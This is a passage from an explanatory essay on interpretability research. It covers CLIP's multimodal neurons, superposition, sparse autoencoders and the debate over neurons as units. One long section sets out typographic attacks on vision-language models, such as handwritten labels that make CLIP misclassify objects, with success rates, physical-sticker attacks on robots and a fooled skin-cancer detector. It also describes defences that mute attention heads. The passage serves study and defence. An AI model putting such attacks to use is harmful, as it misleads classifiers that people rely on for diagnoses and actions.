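Because the formula is approximate, the group checked the sums on the real network. They gave CLIP a blank image, artificially increased the activation of the top neuron of each sum in the last layer, and found that the score for the emotion word went up. This is a causal test, but an easy one, because a blank image is nearly the same everywhere and the approximation holds for such images. The test also covered only the strongest neuron in each sum, so it confirms that one part of "bored" works as described, but not that the two parts add up to boredom.

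The group also arranged all the emotion words on a map and compressed their weights with non-negative matrix factorization. With two factors, the result roughly matched valence and arousal, the two axes psychologists often use to describe moods. With seven, it came close to a standard list of basic emotions, except that affection replaced disgust. CLIP learned from what people write about emotions, so this agreement is at least as much evidence about language as about faces.

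### The apple labelled "iPod"

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its written name, writing that name on something else should make the model misclassify it. Goh and colleagues tested this by sticking handwritten labels on household objects. When they put a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack.

According to the essay's contribution notes, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the group discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. The group chose the words partly by looking at what individual neurons respond to. For example, one neuron responds to rubbish bins and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and another responds to piggy banks, dollar signs and the words "price" and "cheap".

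Chelsea Voss measured how often the attacks work. A program wrote the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, always in the same style. An attack succeeded if it changed the top class to its target. The classifier, a linear one trained on CLIP's neurons, labelled 74.2% of the images correctly without added text.

| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
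|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most effective attacks in the essay succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. This is comparable to optimized adversarial patches, though researchers had tested those on a different network. Covering part of the object can't explain these rates, because that would not make the model label nearly everything a waste container.

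"Shark" came from a search through short ImageNet class names, so it shows only that CLIP connects a written name with its class. The other three texts in the table came from looking at neurons, and none of them names its target. "Meow" is therefore better evidence than "shark" that the neurons are involved in the attacks, even though it worked less often. But the group did not switch off the neurons and repeat the attacks, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on them.

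Readers soon objected that CLIP had not made much of a mistake. The photograph does contain the word "iPod", and a classifier that has to choose one ImageNet class can't output "an apple with a label on it". Captions that described the scene more fully reduced the errors considerably. This is a fair objection to saying that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod, but the attack still causes errors when people use CLIP as a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

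Text can also help CLIP. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort added the correct class name to every test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. However, tiny changes to the pixels could still change the model's answer, and adding another label could then change it back.

### Colour words in the wrong ink

Goh and colleagues compared the attacks to the Stroop effect, which psychologists have studied since 1935. People take longer to name the ink's colour, and make more mistakes, when the word "green" is printed in red ink. The group gave CLIP such pictures and had it complete the caption "my favorite word, written in the color ___". Its error rate was very high. CLIP always performs the same number of steps, so it can't take extra time over a difficult picture as a person would.

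Models that answer in sentences can have the same difficulty. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test with the question "What color is the word in this image?" When the word named a different color from its ink, a model called Kosmos-2 never reported the ink color. The question is ambiguous, so this result alone doesn't prove much. But even when told to ignore the written word, one model named the ink color correctly only 31.1% of the time.

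### How far later models are misled

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *SCAM*, photographing 1,162 scenes in which a handwritten note next to an object names something else. They made a control version of each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note. The model had to choose between the object and the written word, so random guessing would score 50%.

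Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows two of OpenAI's original CLIP models and several larger models that combine an image network with a language model:

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
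| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models in the table process images with CLIP ViT-L-14-336, which on its own chose the written word over the object about two-thirds of the time. The larger LLaVA still named the object 85% of the time. CLIP's activations must therefore retain information about the object, and much of the error arises when CLIP reduces them to a single score for each caption. This supports the readers who said that CLIP still represented the apple.

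A larger language model usually helped, but not always. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference, but training data mattered a lot. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one architecture trained on different collections. The copy trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.7%, while the copy trained on images that OpenAI's CLIP had selected for how well they matched their captions scored 71.2%. CLIP scores images highly when they contain the words of their captions, so this filter may also train the next model to read. Some of the more robust copies may simply be worse at reading.

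Attacks using written words still worked on several models from 2025. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, on 600 pairs of images and questions. Average accuracy fell from 88.9% to 57.1% when the images contained misleading text. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its contrast or font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. So the models were responding to what the words meant, as the 2021 neurons would suggest, rather than to clutter in the picture.

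These models are small, and GPT-4o lost less than three points in an easier test, which shows that the weakness is not inevitable. It matters most where a system takes actions or makes diagnoses. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests physical stickers against robots that handle household objects. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Dyslexify* that added text lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based skin cancer detector by up to 22%.

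### Defences that look for the responsible parts

The first defences did not depend on knowing how CLIP reads. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui left the network unchanged and trained one extra token to put before class names in captions. In one version, accuracy on real photographs with misleading labels rose from 46.8% to 63.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one point. Other researchers retrained CLIP on attacked images or adjusted its output with a learned transformation.

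Hufe and colleagues instead looked for the parts of CLIP that pass on written text, studying versions that process images with a vision transformer. In these versions, attention heads collect information from the patches of the image into an extra vector called the class token, which becomes the network's output. Each head gives the patches and the class token itself weights that add up to 1 and passes on the weighted sum.

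The researchers added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to the text:

score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

Most heads showed no preference, but a few in the second half of the network scored far above the rest. A simple classifier trained on the class token could identify the word in the picture just after these heads, but not before them. The top-scoring head in the smallest model also gave more attention to the patches of some photographs without added text. Many of these photographs contained watermarks or copyright notices.

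To test whether such heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed their attention weights. For example, if a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to patches with text and 0.2 to the other patches, raising the class token's share to 0.8 and keeping the patches in proportion leaves 0.15 for the text and 0.05 for the rest. The network named the object more often as they raised the class token's share, and the written word more often as they lowered it. The 2021 essay reports no such intervention on neurons.

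Their defence, Dyslexify, removes selected heads' contributions to the class token. It tests the heads from the highest score down, selects each one whose removal improves accuracy on attacked images, and stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. It never removed more than 10.1% of the heads. On an attacked version of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model.

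Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked inside the heads as well. They trained a sparse dictionary that splits each head's output into separate features, and tried two ways of finding the heads that read:

- The attribution score estimates how much patches with text contribute to a head's features, compared with other patches.
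- The clarity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. Images that activate a feature for ducks all show ducks, while images that activate a feature for some string of letters may share nothing else.

They then stopped the selected heads from passing on information from the patches. The table shows the percentage of objects named correctly, averaged over five models. The last three columns come from separate collections of photographs with misleading labels.

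| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |

Muting a few heads removes many of the errors and does little harm elsewhere, so finding the responsible parts clearly works. The ranking of the methods is less certain. PAINT has only 110 photographs, so the difference between 70.9 and 71.6 is less than one photograph per model. Defense-Prefix, which uses no knowledge of the network's parts, did better than Dyslexify on one of the three collections. All the defences leave many errors, either because other heads carry text too or because some objects are hard to recognize anyway.

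Muting the heads on every image lowered accuracy on ordinary images, by as much as 2.9 points for the largest model. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by muting a head only when its output was unusually strong for an image without text. However, the defence then corrected the model's answers on somewhat fewer of the attacked images.

These methods protect only the class token. Models like LLaVA also use the activations of individual patches, so the written word can still reach the language model. And only the company that runs a closed model can remove its attention heads. Lu and colleagues therefore edit the image. Their program prompts the model to identify text that might affect its answer, then makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If both copies lead to the same answer, the program uses it. Otherwise it keeps the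 original answer, which preserves answers to questions about the text itself, such as what a sign says, because the two copies should then give different answers. Across four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the attacks had caused and spoiled at most about 1% of the answers that had been right.

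## Is the neuron the right unit? The essays' answers and later evidence

The researchers who defended CLIP against written words worked with attention heads, which the network's design already separates. InceptionV1's design likewise separates each block into branches with filters of different sizes, but a branch holds dozens or hundreds of channels, which can detect different things. Olah's main essays used other units, and the choice changed in nearly every one:

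| Essay | Unit | Reason for the choice | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | Neurons, with doubts | They seemed meaningful more often than random directions | Combinations of neurons |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) | Groups fitted to one photograph | A layer has too many neurons to inspect | Comparison between photographs |
| *Activation Atlas* (2019) | Averages of similar activation vectors | Neurons rarely fire alone | The parts that make up an activation |
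| *Zoom In* (2020) | Directions, in practice mostly neurons | Weights connect fixed units | Features that share neurons |
| *Multimodal Neurons* (2021) | Mostly neurons, and short sums of them | Many had a clear subject | Concepts without a neuron, such as San Francisco |

The changes of unit in 2018 and 2019 had more to do with what a person can view than with how the network works. Nobody can look through 103,488 activations, but six groups or one map will fit on a screen. However, a group fitted to one photograph and an average over a few hundred patches are not fixed parts of InceptionV1, so no weights connect to them. To read weights, the researchers needed units that stay the same from image to image, and only the neurons and fixed directions in the table do.

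*Zoom In* defined features as directions, but the circuits it describes mostly connect single neurons, probably because the group had no good way to find better directions. In CLIP, 76% of a sample of 50 neurons could be interpreted on their own, so it was worth surveying the model neuron by neuron. The group therefore kept returning to neurons while suspecting that they were the wrong unit. It had a guess about why features don't always match single neurons, but no developed theory and no method for recovering the features.

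### Three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues supplied the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x through a layer with fewer neurons and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. With three features and two neurons, a good solution puts the directions 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is then −0.5. With b = 0, the network restores the features like this:

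| Features present | Before the maximum step | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the maximum step sets negative values to zero. When two features occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out.

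The network could instead give two features a neuron each and always output 0 for the third. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The expected squared errors are

separate neurons: p

shared neurons: 0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3 · p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If p is 0.1, the error is 0.1 without sharing and 0.0165 with it, or about six times smaller. If p is 0.5, sharing is slightly worse, raising the error from 0.5 to 0.56. Superposition therefore helps when features are rare, as most things in photographs and text are. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, describes toy networks that fit five features into two neurons as the corners of a pentagon, and eight features into three neurons. It also relays a warning not to expect such tidy shapes in a large model.

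The first neuron in the example responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons and the directions are at right angles. These features just don't line up with the neurons, and rotating the axes would separate them.

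### Recovering features with a second network

If features outnumber neurons, no rotation will separate them all. A sparse autoencoder looks for a larger set of directions. It is a small network that turns an activation vector a into a longer list f, and then turns f back into an approximation of a:

f = max(0, Ea + c)

a′ = Df + d

Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimize

‖a − a′‖² + λ · Σ f[i]

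The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second penalizes activity, so the program searches for accurate descriptions that use few features. Suppose that the columns of D are the three directions from the toy network. The activation (1, 0) could then be described by the feature values (1, 0, 0) or (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), since equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The first description's values add up to 1 and the second's to 2.5, so the first has the smaller penalty.

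Researchers studying language models soon turned from individual neurons to this method. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and instead extracted features from a small one-layer model. Olah and Carter, two founders of *Distill*, co-wrote the paper, having themselves moved from neurons to learned features.

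Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). The family of curve neurons has gaps between some orientations, and the autoencoders found additional curve detectors that fill them. They also split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features.

Some of the extra detectors may not have been hidden. If one neuron responds most to curves at 0° and its neighbour to curves at 45°, a curve halfway between might activate each at 0.7, and an autoencoder with spare capacity could give that combination its own feature. These neurons would already have encoded the curve without superposition. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because some neurons that nobody had been able to interpret also contributed to interpretable features.

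A researcher who uses an autoencoder studies an imperfect copy of the network's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the copy replaces the real activations at one point in a language model, the model typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits would mean replacing activations in several layers, which could do more damage. The estimate is a rough extrapolation, and Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve to extrapolate from is usually hard, but it is a reason to ask how much of the network the features leave out.

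The formula for a′ also assumes that features add up, and that more of a feature means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested both assumptions with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each produced one task, but their sum produced an unrelated one.

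So a direction does not always have one meaning, even in common language models. But Hewitt deliberately optimized the vectors to behave this way, and a model may seldom produce such activations on its own. The altered networks of Geirhos and colleagues raise the same difficulty for optimized images. Hewitt also acknowledged that adding vectors to steer a model and using linear classifiers to read concepts often work well.

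### The messy layers of InceptionV1

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and sorted hundreds of images by hand for the studies of curve detectors and the Trump neuron. In October 2026, by then at the company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the group had misread its best-known evidence. He calls the piece a working hypothesis, and it begins with the network from the *Distill* essays.

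The 2017 appendix described most pictures from mixed5b as nonsensical collages. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that overloaded the late layers, made worse by weak tools, though superposition could also explain the collages. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

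He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated features to share them, the small versions should instead have had many neurons that mixed unrelated features.

This seriously challenges superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's late layers. The old and new networks have the same number of neurons and the same task, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference between them. The experiment does not show what each collage in the original network meant. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. They seemed to have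 spread into neighbouring subjects instead of collecting unrelated ones. This finding depends heavily on his judgement of which subjects are neighbours, and another group might judge differently.

He then returned to the circuit in which a car detector feeds several dog neurons. In 2020 the group interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron does recover it, and nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. If he is right, the main published example of superposition in a trained image network lacks the recovery step this interpretation requires. The toy models still show that networks can use superposition, but not how often ordinary networks do.

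His reinterpretation of unit 55, the neuron for cats and cars, is harder to accept without more tests. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports his view that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared feature in 2020 and found none. It is also not obvious how a V would explain the cat legs on their list. Good tests would include drawings of Vs at different angles and sizes, like those the group used for curves, and photographs of other V-shaped things.

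### How one neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to those it already detects. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to also detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

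The idea goes back to the conjoined neurons described in 2021, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues had suggested that CLIP could not tell some words apart early in training. They could examine only finished networks, whereas Cammarata could watch neurons develop.

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different relationships among the features that share a neuron. Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely interfere, so one is almost no help in predicting the others. Under recursive generalization, a chain of small steps should connect them, and the steps should appear in order during training. Researchers could check for this order in copies of a network saved at different stages of training. It would help to choose the neurons at random and have people write down the expected order beforehand,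 because it is easy to find a plausible path between two ideas afterwards.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Earlier work found far fewer interpretable neurons. In the one-layer model of 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

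A pole is one end of a neuron's range. InceptionV1 replaces negative totals with zero, so its neurons pass on only positive values. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) · (u · x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The first sum works as a gate. When g · x is −5, SiLU gives −0.03 and the neuron is almost silent. When it is 2, SiLU gives 1.76, and the neuron's activation is 1.76 if u · x is 1 and −1.76 if u · x is −1. A neuron could thus be strongly positive for French cities and strongly negative for baseball. Counted as one neuron, it has two unrelated jobs. Counted as two poles, it has one job at each end.

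Separating the poles is sensible, since later layers receive the sign of the activation. But it changes the unit from the neuron to the pole, and it hides the simplest form of superposition. If h = x₁ − x₂, then max(0, h) recovers the first feature and max(0, −h) the second whenever they occur separately. One neuron then represents two features, as *Toy Models of Superposition* describes. If the quality of the two poles were independent, 90% of poles would correspond to about 81% of neurons with one main function at each pole, and those two functions could still be unrelated.

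The percentage also depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. Cammarata says so and warns against relying on any single score. His tools made mistakes in both directions. One listed "unrelated jobs" for a neuron about the *Titanic* because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

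### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Media Monitor* quotes several experts who were not persuaded by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who had led the study of the CoinRun agent, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

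Three weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts: a component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many blocks of neurons.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for every token. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of what the neurons do happens when they fire strongly. For those strong firings, they traced which earlier components had driven the neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". The majority of neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which passed three kinds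 of test:

- A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off, at high activations.
- Agents wrote text that excited the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

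The first test is fairly easy because random text will rarely contain anything close to the neuron's subject. The experiments that asked people to choose between two very different photographs had the same weakness. The simulation is more demanding because it has to predict the activation strength at each token, and its predictions have to work inside the model. The third test is a text version of feature visualization that uses an agent instead of the gradient. It has the same limitation as the original, since text that strongly activates a neuron may not be what usually activates it.

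These tests improve on the essay because a wrong description could fail them. They also depend on how Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role. If texts about two subjects activate a neuron through the same components and have the same downstream effect, the researchers count one role, even if the subjects look unrelated to a reader. They still accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's judgement of meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders. This removes one practical argument for autoencoders, that circuits built from neurons would be too large to trace, but it does not show that each neuron in the circuit has a single meaning.

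### What fires a neuron and what it writes

The *Distill* essays identified a neuron mainly by what excited it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at the other end. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector w, multiplied by its activation:

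contribution = activation · w

The input determines how much of w the neuron adds and with which sign, but not the direction. One can translate w into words with a tool called the J-lens.

For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron combines computer security with the Bible, but its only function in the output is to add "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name.

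Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

The 1% and Cammarata's 90% don't confirm each other, because Shone and Dunlap counted the times a neuron fired, while Cammarata counted poles. A neuron that fires for ten unrelated reasons can also pass Shone and Dunlap's test if it writes the same thing each time. Someone who wants to know what a photograph or a sentence contains would call that neuron ambiguous, because they still have to know which of the ten reasons applied, but this may not matter to someone who wants to know how the model will answer.

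In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers tested practical uses of neurons, selecting them by both what activates them and what they output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with them worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also need no extra training or labels.

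### How many neurons, and where superposition may remain

The figure of 92.2% also drew a reply. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold:

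| Family | Range of model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of neurons kept in the same model rose from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% with a better way of choosing them. In two other mixtures of experts, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping tokens with a standard clustering program made neurons look almost as selective.

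None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, but it shows that little follows from that claim. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a perfect label, a complete account of one token would still involve 286,000 of them. This partly supports Hilton's complaint. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to models whose architectures are secret.

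Clean neurons and superposition may also coexist in one model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression far more because it has to carry information between all the layers. Linsefors argues that compressing the neurons too would create too much noise from interference, and that correcting the noise would probably take more resources than the compression saved. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into working parts, which produced fewer active parts than there were neurons.

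This fits the original theory better than the argument over neurons might suggest. The toy network computes h = Wx without setting negative values of h to zero, so its "neurons" behave more like the entries of a residual stream than like the neurons of InceptionV1. A researcher could therefore describe the steps of a computation with neurons and the information passed between steps with learned directions.

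InceptionV1 has no residual stream. Each layer works directly on the previous layer's output, so Linsefors's division can't explain Gorton's curve detectors or unit 55. The dispute about InceptionV1 is still about particular neurons. Cammarata's retrained version makes superposition a much weaker explanation for the late layers. But the best evidence for features spread over several neurons comes from the early layers, which he did not describe as messy.

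Anthropic's interpretability team has lowered the priority of the search for the right unit. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable components. It now focuses on work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and studies models at several levels of abstraction.
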